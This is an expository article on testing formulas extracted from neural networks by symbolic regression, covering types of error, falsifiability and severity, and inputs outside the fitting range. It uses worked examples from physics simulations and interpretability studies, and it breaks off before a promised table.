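# Testing laws extracted from neural networks with out-of-range and adversarial inputs

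## What an extracted law is and what it describes

An extracted law is a short formula, with fixed constants, meant to describe what a trained neural network, or one part of it, computes. Many examples come from physics, where researchers train a network on measurements or simulations and want an equation they can read. Such a formula can match all the data used to fit it and still be wrong on other inputs. Testing it properly means trying inputs that could show it to be false: inputs outside the range of the fit, inputs on which competing formulas disagree, and inputs found by deliberately searching for failures.

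A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers using a large set of constants called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples, and then the weights are fixed. The calculation runs in stages. Each stage is a smaller function that works on the numbers from the stage before, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. A common kind of stage is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a stack of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step between them. Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation exactly, but the MLP in the example below has roughly 200,000 weights, which makes its formula too long for anyone to read.

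Symbolic regression searches for both the shape of an equation and its constants. It combines variables, constants and operations such as + and × into candidate expressions and keeps the short ones that fit the data. Ordinary regression fixes the shape in advance, such as a straight line, and finds only the constants that fit best. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a text on validating machine learning in physics, lists approximate laws and conserved quantities among the things people hope to find with symbolic regression. When the data are the inputs and outputs of a trained network, or of one of its parts, the search is called symbolic distillation, and the expression it finds is an extracted law.

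### From a network to a formula

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which researchers build a network whose parts match the structure of the problem, train it, fit a formula to each part, and replace the parts with the formulas. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents a software library of the same name that implements this method. One of the paper's test problems is a good worked example because its answer is well known.

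Four simulated particles move in a plane and attract each other with a force of size m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of a pair and r is the distance between them. A neural network receives each particle's position, velocity, charge and mass, and has to predict its acceleration. One MLP, the edge model, is the part that the extracted law would replace. It takes the features of two particles and returns a few numbers, the message from one particle to the other. The network adds up the messages that arrive at a particle, and a second MLP, the node model, turns the total into an acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since a particle's acceleration is the sum of the pairwise forces on it divided by its mass.

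Training a network first can make a formula easier to find. Tan and colleagues report that symbolic regression on the raw data fails to find the force, and Cranmer and colleagues explain this kind of failure by counting the candidates. Suppose the answer is one formula nested inside another, and the search has to go through a billion candidates for each. Searching for both at once means 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network has already separated the two functions, each can be searched for on its own, for a total of 2 × 10⁹ candidates.

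SymTorch first wraps the edge model in code that saves the model's inputs and outputs as data pass through the network. Tan and colleagues used 5,000 random examples from their test set, which was 15 per cent of their data. The region those examples come from is the law's fitting range. Tan and colleagues also made the search easier by replacing raw coordinates with the differences Δx and Δy and the distance r.

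PySR, the search program inside SymTorch, then evolves several separate populations of formulas. It repeatedly draws a few formulas from a population, ranks them by accuracy and simplicity, and usually copies the best one with a change, such as a swapped operator, an added or deleted term, or a piece exchanged with another formula. It also tunes the constants numerically, simplifies expressions such as x + x + x to 3x, and moves some formulas between populations. Complexity is the number of nodes in the formula when written as a tree, so m₂ · Δx has a complexity of three because it contains two variables and a multiplication.

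The search returns a list called the Pareto front, which contains the formula with the lowest error at each level of complexity. Here is most of the list for one of the two numbers in the message. The loss is the average gap between the formula and the edge model's output, and k is a small fitted constant that differs from row to row. The scores are calculated from the published losses using the rule explained below.

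| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0888 | – |
| 10 | k / (r(r + Δx)) + 0.08 | 0.0843 | 0.040 |
| 12 | k Δx / r³ + 0.08 | 0.0687 | 0.102 |
| 14 | k m₂ Δx / r³ + 0.08 | 0.0513 | 0.146 |
| 16 | k m₂ (Δx + Δy) / r³ + 0.08 | 0.0260 | 0.340 |
| 18 | k m₂ (Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ + 0.08 | 0.0128 | 0.354 |
| 20 | k (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ + 0.08 | 0.0125 | 0.012 |

(The published line for complexity 18 has no k. As printed it has only sixteen nodes, though, and the line below it has a factor of 0.01 in the same place, so a constant has probably gone missing.)

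Longer formulas nearly always fit better, so the lowest loss is a poor guide. The selection rule asks how much each extra unit of complexity buys:

score = −(ln L₂ − ln L₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

L₂ and c₂ are the loss and complexity of a formula, and L₁ and c₁ are those of the next simpler one on the list. Going from complexity 16 to 18 cuts the loss from 0.0260 to 0.0128, so the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.709, or 0.354 per unit of complexity. Adding two more units barely reduces the loss. The formula at 18 is therefore selected, though only by a small margin over its simpler neighbour.

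According to PySR's *API Reference*, the default rule considers only formulas whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest on the list, a condition that the formula in the SymTorch paper omits. Only the last two rows of the table meet this condition. The selected formula stays the same there, but the condition can change the selection in other cases. SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, a code tutorial, prints the lists for a spring force while the search is still running. About 12 per cent of the way through, log(r) · (Δx + Δy) has the highest score, with a loss of 0.252. The lowest loss at that point is 0.148, so the cut-off is 0.222, and the default rule selects log(r) · (Δx + 0.71Δy) instead. Neither is the spring law, which has 1 − 1/r in place of log(r). These two expressions are nearly equal around r = 1, but at r = 5, 1 − 1/r is 0.8 and log(r) is 1.6.

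The r³ in the winning formula for the attracting particles is consistent with an inverse-square force. The x-component of such a force is its size times Δx/r, and 1/r² times Δx/r is Δx/r³. The mixture Δx + 0.59Δy arises because the message can be a linear transformation of the true force. Forces on a particle add up, and so do messages. If the node model turns each message into the right force, it must also turn the sum of two messages into the sum of two forces, which makes it linear in the message. When a message has as many components as the force, the node model is also invertible in the message, so the message must be a linear transformation of the true force. Cranmer and colleagues first gave this argument, in a version that sets the particle's mass aside. Nothing in training aligns the message with the x-axis, so its components can mix Δx and Δy.

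The last step replaces the edge model with the formula. The resulting hybrid keeps trained weights everywhere else, and these can be trained further to compensate for the formula's errors. After that training, the hybrid is a different function from the original network, so a tester should say which of the two the law is supposed to match.

Extraction does not always recover the right law, because an accurate network may not have a part that any short formula fits. Tan and colleagues trained five versions of the network on each of four force laws and fitted formulas to two message components each time, so each version had eight chances to yield the right form. The two versions whose messages ended up with exactly two components did so all eight times, ignoring a few stray constants and missing directions. A version with 100-component messages and no pressure to keep them compact did so only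 four times, even though it predicted accelerations about as well.

### The network or the world

Look again at the winning formula. The force is m₁m₂/r², and m₁, the mass of the particle that receives the message, is missing.

Tan and colleagues list the missing m₁ as a limitation and explain it. Acceleration is force divided by m₁, and the network's predictions are the same whether it divides in the node model, after adding up the messages, or in the edge model, before adding them up. Apparently it divided in the edge model. Whether the omission is a mistake then depends on what the formula describes. It is wrong by a factor of m₁ as the force law of the simulated world, but it may be exactly right as a description of the edge model, in which case adding the mass would make it worse.

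An extracted law can be meant to describe either the network or the world that supplied its training data. Researchers often have both in mind. The abstract of the SymTorch paper opens with the question of what functions network components learn, then reports the discovery of physical laws. Other work has one clear target. Tan and colleagues fit a formula to a small language model's answers to three-digit multiplication problems to learn about the model, not about multiplication. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) targets the world, using a network only as an intermediate step from galaxy survey data to a formula for how stars and gas in galaxies accelerate.

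Laws about the world and laws about a network call for different standards. *MorphingNet* (2026), which presents another symbolic regression method, holds that a discovered formula need not be the true one, "if one exists", as long as it is accurate within the domain of the data and consistent with established theory. That is a sensible standard for laws about the world. A network, however, certainly has a true function, because its weights specify it completely. The only open question is how closely a short formula can approximate that function.

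The target of a law can also change while it is being built. After fitting formulas to the parts of their networks, Cranmer and colleagues combined the formulas and refit the constants to the original data, to keep approximation errors from accumulating. This is good practice when the goal is a law about the world. But the resulting formula takes its shape from the network and its constants from the data, so any mismatch with the network is partly deliberate.

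Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that the laws they extracted from a network differed from the law that governed its training data. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated orbits of planets around a sun. On orbits held back from training, it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score. They then trained it further to output the size of the gravitational force, and ran PySR on those outputs with the true masses and distance as variables. PySR produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

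All five formulas are nonsense as laws about the world, and they may not describe the network either. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the transformer receives only a long string of coordinates, not m₁, m₂ and r themselves. Perhaps no short formula in those three variables describes what it computes, and PySR returned the best of several poor fits each time. We would need to check each formula against the transformer's outputs on new inputs to tell which explanation is right.

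### Three errors

Write f(x) for the network's output on an input x, g(x) for the law's output and t(x) for the true value. There are three differences to keep track of:

- the law-network error, g(x) − f(x)
- the law-world error, g(x) − t(x)
- the network-world error, f(x) − t(x)

The first and third add up to the second. Taking sizes and ignoring signs gives the triangle inequality:

|g(x) − t(x)| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − t(x)|

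If a law is close to the network and the network is close to the truth, the law must also be close to the truth. More generally, any two of the three errors (law to network, network to truth, and law to truth) limit how large the third can be.

A small error of one kind does not show whether the other two are small. Suppose the true value is 10, the network returns 13 and the law returns 10.2. The law-world error is only 0.2, but the law differs from the network by 2.8. This can happen in practice. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the formulas that Tan and colleagues extracted from a network predicted new trajectories better than the network did.

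The inequality also holds for mean absolute errors and root-mean-square errors, as long as all the averages are taken over the same inputs. It can fail for mean squared errors, which many papers report. If the law's output is 1 above the network's and the network's is 1 above the true value, those two squared errors add up to 2, but the squared error between the law and the true value is 4.

All three errors must also refer to the same quantity. In the particle example, the law misses the edge model's output by 0.0128 on average, and the network misses the true accelerations by 23.77. These numbers can't be added, because the first is in units of message and the second in units of acceleration. Messages exist only inside the network, and a law about an internal part like this has no law-world error until that part is related to a physical quantity. One way to do this is to put the formula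 into the network and compare the hybrid's final predictions with the true accelerations. Another is to check how well a linear combination of the true force components reproduces the messages. Cranmer and colleagues did this for the inverse-square force in two dimensions and got an R² of 0.993 for a network with two-component messages, against 0.004 for one with a hundred components and no constraint. The most active message components in the second network had almost no linear relationship to the force.

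### Where the right answers come from

A tester can measure the law-network error on any input by running both the law and the network on it and subtracting one output from the other. The input can include particles a thousand times heavier than any in the training data, distances that no simulation covered, or combinations that nobody has measured. The network's output may be absurd as physics, but it is still the correct reference, because the error measures how well the law describes what the network computes.

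Measuring the law-world error requires true values. In the particle example these are easy to get, because the "world" is a simulator that runs on a known force law. Astronomers testing a law about galaxies have only the galaxies in their surveys and cannot create one with ten times the mass.

The inputs to parts deep inside a network are activations, and a tester can easily feed in a set of activations that no input to the whole network would ever produce. A disagreement found this way between the law and the part is real, but it may never affect anything the network does.

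Testers have so much freedom to choose inputs that it is a little odd to test only on data like the data they already have. The usual check, a random held-out split, shuffles the data, fits the law to most of it and measures the error on the rest. This catches formulas that have only memorised their data, but it does not test the law outside the fitting range, because shuffling puts points from the same region in both sets. Changing the law outside that region leaves its held-out score exactly the same, however many test points are used. Even inside the range, a random sample can miss small regions where the law fails. If a law fails on one input in 10,000, then 5,000 random test points have about a 61 per cent chance of missing every failure.

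In *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, for example, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on known functions and fitted formulas to every layer. They used a random 80 per cent of the samples for training and the rest for testing. One of the functions was 2 sin(x) cos(y), with x and y between −1 and 1, and the law they extracted for the whole network was 1.69 sin(x) − 0.01y + 0.0021.

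The law in effect replaces the cosine with its average, since cos(y) averages 0.84 between −1 and 1, and twice 0.84 is 1.68. Inside that range, the law differs from the true function by at most about half a unit. Outside it, at x = 1 and y = π, the true value is −1.68 and the law gives +1.39, but no random split of the original data contains a point like that.

Comparing the law with the true function measures only the law-world error, so it cannot show whether the network or the search lost the cosine. Holding x fixed in the network and varying y would show which one did, and takes a fraction of a second. Luo and colleagues change what they compare their formulas with at the edge of the range. Inside it, they judge the formulas by closeness to the network. Outside it, in a domain five times as large, they observe that LIME, a method that fits a separate simple model around each input, stays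 closest to the network, but they still rate their own formulas higher because these tend toward the true function.

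## What would refute an extracted law

An extracted law is hard to refute if the target it is meant to match changes at the edge of the fitting range, as it did for Luo and colleagues. The law's defenders can then excuse a mismatch with one target by saying the law was meant to match the other.

A law can fail a test only if its author settles five things beforehand: the formula with its constants, the target (network or world), the stated domain, the tolerance and the error measure. The stated domain is the set of inputs on which the law should hold. The tolerance is the largest disagreement allowed between the law and its target. The error measure is the rule that combines many disagreements into one number, such as their average or maximum.

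Suppose one part of a network takes the positions of two particles and returns a single number, and symbolic regression on that part gives 3/r², where r is the distance between the particles. A complete claim would be that the part's output is within 0.05 of 3/r² for every pair of positions with r between 0.5 and 5. A tester tries a pair at r = 4. The law gives 0.1875 and the part returns 0.25, so the gap is 0.0625 and the claim is false. If any of the five things is missing, though, someone who likes the law has a way out:

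- **Constants.** If the claim is only that the output is some constant divided by r², then 4/r² gives exactly 0.25. Other distances could still expose a wrong shape, but a formula that gains a new constant after every failure can fit any finite set of results.
- **Target.** If the true force at r = 4 is 0.19, the defender can say that the law was about the world all along.
- **Domain.** The defender can say that the law was only meant for r below 4.
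- **Tolerance.** The defender can say that 0.0625 is close enough.
- **Error measure.** If the average gap over a thousand test inputs is 0.01, the law passes on average even though it fails at r = 4.

Any of these replies might be reasonable, but if one is always available, no output of the network could count against the law.

Tolerances are hard to choose. A fixed tolerance of 0.05 is strict at r = 0.5, where the law gives 12, and loose at r = 5, where it gives 0.12. If the domain ran to r = 10 and the part did compute 3/r², the formula "0" would also pass everywhere beyond r = 7.75. A tolerance of, say, 5 per cent of the output would make more sense there. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues tell researchers to define scope and success criteria before they apply a method, but admit that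 thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and need to be calibrated by experiment. One way to calibrate the tolerance for an extracted law is to add errors of different sizes to the part's output and see how large they must be before the network's final predictions change noticeably.

### Severe tests

Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, calls a theory falsifiable if it rules out some possible observations, which he calls its potential falsifiers. An output of 0.25 at r = 4 is a potential falsifier of the claim above. In Popper's view, a theory's content lies only in what it rules out, so a law with a wider domain or a tighter tolerance has more content. Popper (1962) recalls friends who admired the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler for seeming to explain practically everything in their fields, which he came to see as a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia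 of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his remedy, that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

Even a falsifiable law can pass a test that had no chance of refuting it. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo addresses this problem with the idea of severity. According to Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, a claim has passed severely when the test probably would have found evidence against it if it were false. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* splits Mayo and Aris Spanos's definition into two conditions: the data must agree with the claim, and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

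The spring force shows why the second condition matters. If a part computes 1 − 1/r and the extracted law is log(r), then with a tolerance of 0.05 the law would pass at a million test points between r = 0.75 and r = 1.35, but a single point at r = 5 would refute it.

Part of a test's severity is easy to calculate when the inputs are random. If a law fails on a fraction q of the inputs that the tester samples from, the chance that n independent samples include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the law fails on one input in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of catching a failure.

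A tester can also check a test's severity by running it on something false. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) did this with methods for explaining language models. Property inference, one of these methods, scored highly even on random or corrupted features, so its high scores on real features were weak evidence. An equivalent check for an extracted law is to delete a variable from the formula, refit the constants and repeat the test. If the damaged formula also passes, the original's pass is weak evidence for the law.

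Setting the pass threshold in advance also helps. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, set numerical thresholds before the analysis so that nobody could quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. It credits these thresholds with three of its most useful results, including a clear negative answer to one conjecture.

Rubin (2025) is more sceptical about preregistration, the practice of recording a plan for a test before running it. He argues that if researchers may deviate from the plan, the deviations raise the error rate by an unknown amount and readers can no longer judge how severe the test was. This is a serious problem where data are scarce, as for astronomers with a single galaxy survey. It matters less for laws about a network, because a tester who has strayed from the plan can write a new one and run it on fresh inputs, often within minutes.

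### Duhem's problem

A counterexample shows that some assumption behind the prediction is false, but that assumption may not be the formula. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment in physics never tests a single hypothesis in isolation. Newton's theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. In Duhem's view, this result showed that at least one of the theory's assumptions was false, but not which one. The false assumption could have been that light consists of particles, or it could have been one about how water attracts them.

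Scientists faced with a failed prediction therefore have to choose what to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two well-known cases. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist, and the anomaly remained unexplained until general relativity. Both rescues were reasonable when astronomers proposed them, because each gave them a place to look for the missing planet. Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* argues, against those who make too much of Duhem's argument, that a rescue can be logically possible without being reasonable.

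When an extracted law disagrees with a network, there are at least five suspects, and a tester can investigate most of them separately.

- **The constants.** Refit only the constants, using new inputs. If one new set removes the failures and still works on further inputs, the shape of the formula was right.
- **The choice of variables.** The law 3/r² implies that only distance matters. The tester can rotate the pair of particles without changing r and compare the outputs. If both outputs are within 0.05 of the same value, they can't differ by more than 0.1. A larger difference refutes every formula in r alone at that tolerance, whatever its constants.
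- **The domain.** Check that the input really is inside it. Two variables can each have an ordinary value and still form a combination that the domain excludes.
- **Numerical precision.** For small x, (1 − cos x)/x² is very close to 0.5. At x = 0.0001, though, 32-bit arithmetic rounds cos x to exactly 1 and the formula returns 0. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic exposes the mistake.
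- **The shape of the formula.** This is the main suspect once the other four are cleared.

The check on the variables is an example of what *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls analytical falsification, in which a claim that a function has some symmetry is refuted if the symmetry doesn't hold.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without dissecting him, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Someone testing a law against a network is much closer to the watchmaker. If the law is about the world, the tester is back in the doctor's position and must also consider that the network may have learned the wrong thing or that the data may be faulty.

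### Refutation or a narrower domain

If a tester has ruled out every explanation for a law's failure except the shape of the formula, should researchers drop the law or keep it for a smaller set of inputs?

The first argument for dropping the law is that it covers every input in its domain, so one genuine counterexample makes it false. Anyone with the weights can reproduce that counterexample, because a network with fixed weights returns the same output every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. In ordinary science, observations can be mistaken, and Popper accepted that scientists don't reject a theory over a few stray results that nobody can reproduce. Narrowing the domain also has no natural end, because defenders can exclude each failure as it appears, until the domain contains only inputs that somebody has already checked and the law just summarizes test results.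 And if the formula is meant to describe what the part computes, a failure just outside the fitting range suggests that the part computes something else. For example, 1.69 sin(x) resembles 2 sin(x) cos(y) over a small range of y, but they are different functions.

Defenders of narrowing can reply that a short formula almost never equals a network with 200,000 weights. If a law has to hold on every possible input, nearly all extracted laws are false, and calling one refuted doesn't separate the good from the bad. Physicists keep false theories that work within limits, and they used Newton's to find Neptune. Extracted laws can also be expected to have limits, because training adjusts a network's behaviour on inputs like the training data, and its behaviour far from that data is a side effect. A formula that captures the trained behaviour and misses the side effects may be what researchers want.

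*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a language model. Other researchers had used chat-formatted text to identify a feature (a pattern in the activations) linked to refusing requests. The finding did not generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text. The claim that this feature represents refusal is therefore false in general, though it may be true and useful if limited to chats.

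The two sides are mostly judging different claims. A counterexample inside the stated domain refutes the author's original claim. The narrower claim is new and untested, because the author chose its boundary after seeing the failures. Popper's rule that a theory with altered definitions must be "re-examined as if it were new" fits this case well. For an extracted law, that means testing it on inputs that were not used to choose the formula or the boundary.

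Popper also accepts a rescuing hypothesis only if it makes a theory more testable, and narrowing a law's domain makes it less testable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* says that any such repair should aim to produce new, falsifiable predictions. Saying only that the law fails below r = 0.3 predicts very little, but adding that it fails because the simulator capped the force there lets a tester check whether the part's output levels off at short distances, as the explanation predicts.

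Whether a failure refutes a law or only shows where it stops holding depends most on whether the author stated the law's domain beforehand. If so, a failure inside that domain refutes the law, while a failure outside it shows how far the law extends without contradicting the author's claim. If not, the fitting range is a fair default, because it is the only region where the author had evidence. But an author who announces a general law of force has claimed a wider domain and has to accept tests outside the fitting range.

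The share of the domain where the law fails also matters. Popper counted a theory as falsified only when scientists had found a reproducible effect that contradicted it, described by a hypothesis that had itself survived testing. For an extracted law, that hypothesis could be "the error exceeds 0.05 whenever r is above 3.8", which the tester then checks on new inputs. With numerical inputs, a failure at an isolated point is rare. For example, if the error between the law and the network can change by at most 2 per unit of input, and it exceeds the tolerance by 0.1 at some point, then it exceeds the tolerance everywhere within 0.05 of that point. A failing region that fills a fifth of the domain is a reason to drop the law, while a very small one may only require stating an exception.

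Failures matter more when they are close to real data, since a part may never receive the more unusual activations that a tester can feed it. A rough measure of closeness is the distance from the failing input to the nearest saved activation, divided by the typical distance between neighbouring saved activations. A ratio near 1 means that the part could easily receive an input like the one that failed.

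The network may be erratic near the inputs where the law fails, with tiny changes in input causing large changes in output, just as a language model may answer a reworded question differently. No short formula could fit such behaviour, so the failure is no reason to prefer a rival law, though it still limits how well the law describes the network. If the law is meant to describe the world, the tester needs to compare it with true values, because an erratic network is a poor reference.

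Finally, another part of the network may be producing the answer. For example, a network might multiply small numbers in one part and large numbers in another. A law about the first part could then be right on every input but fail for large numbers as a description of the whole network's answers. To check for this, the tester can compare the law's formula with the part's output, then replace that output with a constant and see whether the final answer changes. If the formula matches the part's output but the final answer doesn't change, the law about the part still holds, and the law about the whole network needs a narrower domain.

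### Does a determined search always find a failure?

One objection is that a hard enough search will find a failure in any law, so finding a failure carries no information.

Whether a search finds a counterexample to a complete claim depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose a part computes sin(x), the law is x − x³/6, and the tolerance is 0.01. For x between −1 and 1, the largest gap is 0.0081, so no search will find a counterexample, however long it runs. If the domain extends to 3, the gap at x = 3 is 1.64, and almost any search will find one.

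The objection is partly persuasive because of statistics, where Mayo warns that data dredging and multiple testing can often lead researchers to infer effects that aren't there. If researchers test 100 non-existent effects and accept a 5 per cent risk of error each time, they should expect about five false discoveries. Counterexamples are different because the tester can recompute each one. If the part returns 0.25 at r = 4, the gap of 0.0625 is real whether the tester tried one input or a million.

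Dredging is a bigger worry for the law itself. Symbolic regression tries a huge number of formulas and returns a list even when no simple law underlies the data, as the force formula with cos(cos(2.19m₁)) suggests. Mayo (2008) traces the usual ban on using the same data to construct and test a claim to the need for severe tests. When a formula is chosen for its fit to the data, that fit is weak support for it, since the search would probably have found some formula that fit well anyway.

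When the domain is enormous, every short formula may fail somewhere. If so, the existence of a failure is weak evidence against a law, and the tester should consider how large the failure is, how far it is from real data and how much effort it took to find. Suppose a search finds some failure in 99 per cent of bad laws and 90 per cent of good ones. Finding a failure then multiplies the odds that a law is bad by only 1.1. If the search finds a failure close to real data in 80 per cent of bad laws and 5 per cent of good ones, finding one multiplies the odds by 16. A tester could estimate such rates by running the same search, with the same amount of computation, on formulas for small networks built to compute known functions.

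### When a good score goes to the worse explanation

The choice of error measure can change which explanation scores best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) gives evidence of this for circuits, which are subnetworks that researchers offer as explanations of some behaviour, such as picking the right name to complete a sentence. Circuits are usually scored on faithfulness. Researchers keep the circuit running, replace the signals from the rest of the network, and measure how close the output probabilities stay to those of the intact network. The replacements can be signals from another prompt, averages over many prompts, or zeros.

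Geng and colleagues tested whether this score can be higher for the worse of two circuits. They used 14 tasks, four on pretrained language models (mostly GPT-2 small) and ten on small networks built to contain a known mechanism. They compared only circuits of equal size, so neither had the advantage of extra components. For each pair, they measured faithfulness on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact network, always using replacement signals from other prompts. On one task, they counted correct answers instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better answers has the lower faithfulness score.

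The researchers first made circuits by swapping components in and out of known ones. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs of these altered circuits on the four language-model tasks. The researchers then used four automatic methods to find circuits. The table shows how often the score misranked pairs of these circuits on the same tasks, for each of the three kinds of replacement signal. The last column gives the average loss in accuracy, in percentage points, when the signals came from another prompt and the score ranked the worse circuit higher.

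| Method | Other prompt | Average | Zeros | Loss (other prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 |

The losses in the last column are small. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so one percentage point is about three answers out of 300, and some of these reversals may be chance. Others are too large to be chance. In the experiment with altered circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on the language-model tasks involved losses of at least five points, even when the replacement signals came from other prompts. When the replacement signals were zeros, 10,607 of 16,234 did.

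Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacement signals, some of which reach the circuit's own components and make them compute under unusual conditions. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits in which the mistake appeared on both sets of prompts and amounted to at least half a point. They restored some of the intact network's signals, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one combination made the score favour the better circuit on both sets.

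This is good evidence that the altered conditions contribute to the mistakes. But matching the network's answers doesn't prove that a circuit uses the same mechanism, so the "better" circuit is better only in its behaviour. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit couldn't compute itself. Some disagreement between the two measures is unsurprising, because faithfulness compares whole probability distributions while the other measure counts matching answers.

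Extracted laws face a similar problem. Comparing a formula with the part of the network it describes, on inputs saved from normal runs, avoids this problem because nothing in the network changes. But when researchers insert the formula into the network and score the hybrid, the later stages receive slightly wrong inputs, and the score depends partly on how those stages respond. A formula that matches the part more closely could therefore produce a worse hybrid. Testers should decide beforehand which comparison will determine whether the law is refuted, and report both.

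### Claims that make predictions

Several papers from 2026 call for higher standards in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute it. *Position* (2026) offers a checklist for papers that explain models, which includes whether any experiment could refute the main claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers should specify the quantity a claim is about, the kinds of intervention it covers, and the explanations that can't be told apart using the evidence. For an extracted law, these explanations include every rival formula that has agreed with it, within the tolerance, on all the inputs tested so far.

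Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None of the four families of methods they grade meets all three standards. Attention maps meet none, and no family clearly meets the standard for prediction. Symbolic distillation isn't among the four, but it has an advantage in prediction because a formula gives a definite number for every input where it is defined. Its record on reproducibility is more mixed. When Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas.

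Lee and colleagues use an imaginary translation model to show why prediction matters. The model translates English into Spanish, which usually marks a doctor as male or female even when the English doesn't. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form, and it could be responding either to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be a harmful bias. If it responds to men, the model is translating gender correctly. Both descriptions fit every training example, and they lead to different predictions only for sentences absent from the training data, such as one about a female doctor or a male nurse.

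## Inputs outside the fitting range

The training data for the imaginary translation model included sentences about doctors and sentences about women, but none about female doctors. A sentence about a female doctor is therefore out of range, even though every word in it occurs in the data. Inputs can fall outside the fitting range in several other ways, and a law that holds for one kind of out-of-range input may fail for another.

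The simplest out-of-range inputs have values larger or smaller than any in the fitting data. If researchers fitted 3/r² to pairs of particles with r between 0.5 and 5, then r = 8 and r = 0.2 are both out of range. Small values are easy to forget, but they are often the harder test for a law that divides by its input. This law falls only from 0.12 to 0.05 as r increases from 5 to 8, but it rises from 12 to 75 as r decreases from 0.5 to 0.2.

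An input can also combine ordinary values in a new way. Suppose two inputs x and y are equal in every example in the fitting data. The laws x² and xy then fit equally well, but at x = 1 and y = 0, x² gives 1 and xy gives 0. Testers often detect such inputs with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the fitting data. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Here the hull is a piece of the line x = y, and the point (1, 0) lies off it. If the data form a ring, however, the hull includes the empty centre, which a tester should still treat as out of range. Measuring the distance to the nearest data point detects this case.

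A sequence can fall outside the fitting range because it is too long or too deeply nested, even if each element is ordinary. Suppose a network is trained on strings nested at most four deep to tell whether their brackets match. One rule that fits counts open brackets without limit, and another stops counting at four. The rules agree on every training string but differ on five opening brackets followed by four closing ones. The rule that stops at four ends with a count of zero and wrongly accepts that string.

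Finally, a tester can build inputs by hand with a structure that random sampling would practically never produce, such as a checkerboard of up and down spins in a model of a magnet. On a 16-by-16 grid, only two of the 2²⁵⁶ possible arrangements are checkerboards. Some hand-built inputs also have a known answer, so the tester can check the law without a simulator. For example, if a law of attraction is applied to three equal masses evenly spaced along a line, the total force on the middle one must be zero.

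### How far out to go

A tester who tries larger values has to decide how much larger they should be. A classical result by the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev partly answers this question for polynomials.

Take two laws that are polynomials in one input x, of degree at most n. Rescale x so that the fitting range runs from −1 to 1, and suppose the laws differ by at most e everywhere in it. Then at any x outside the range,

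|difference at x| ≤ e · |Tₙ(x)|

where Tₙ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree n. The ones needed here are T₂ = 2x² − 1, T₃ = 4x³ − 3x and T₅ = 16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x. Between −1 and 1, Tₙ swings back and forth between −1 and 1, and touches these limits n + 1 times in alternation.

To prove the bound, suppose the difference between the laws exceeds it at some point outside the range. We can then shrink the difference by a constant factor, flipping its sign if necessary, until it equals e · Tₙ at that point. Inside the range, the shrunken difference is always smaller than e in size, while e · Tₙ alternates between e and −e. The two curves therefore cross n times inside the range, and they also meet once outside it. But two different polynomials of degree at most n can't meet n + 1 times, so the difference can't exceed the bound.

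Here are the numbers for laws that agree within 0.01 inside the range. The last column assumes a tolerance of 0.05.

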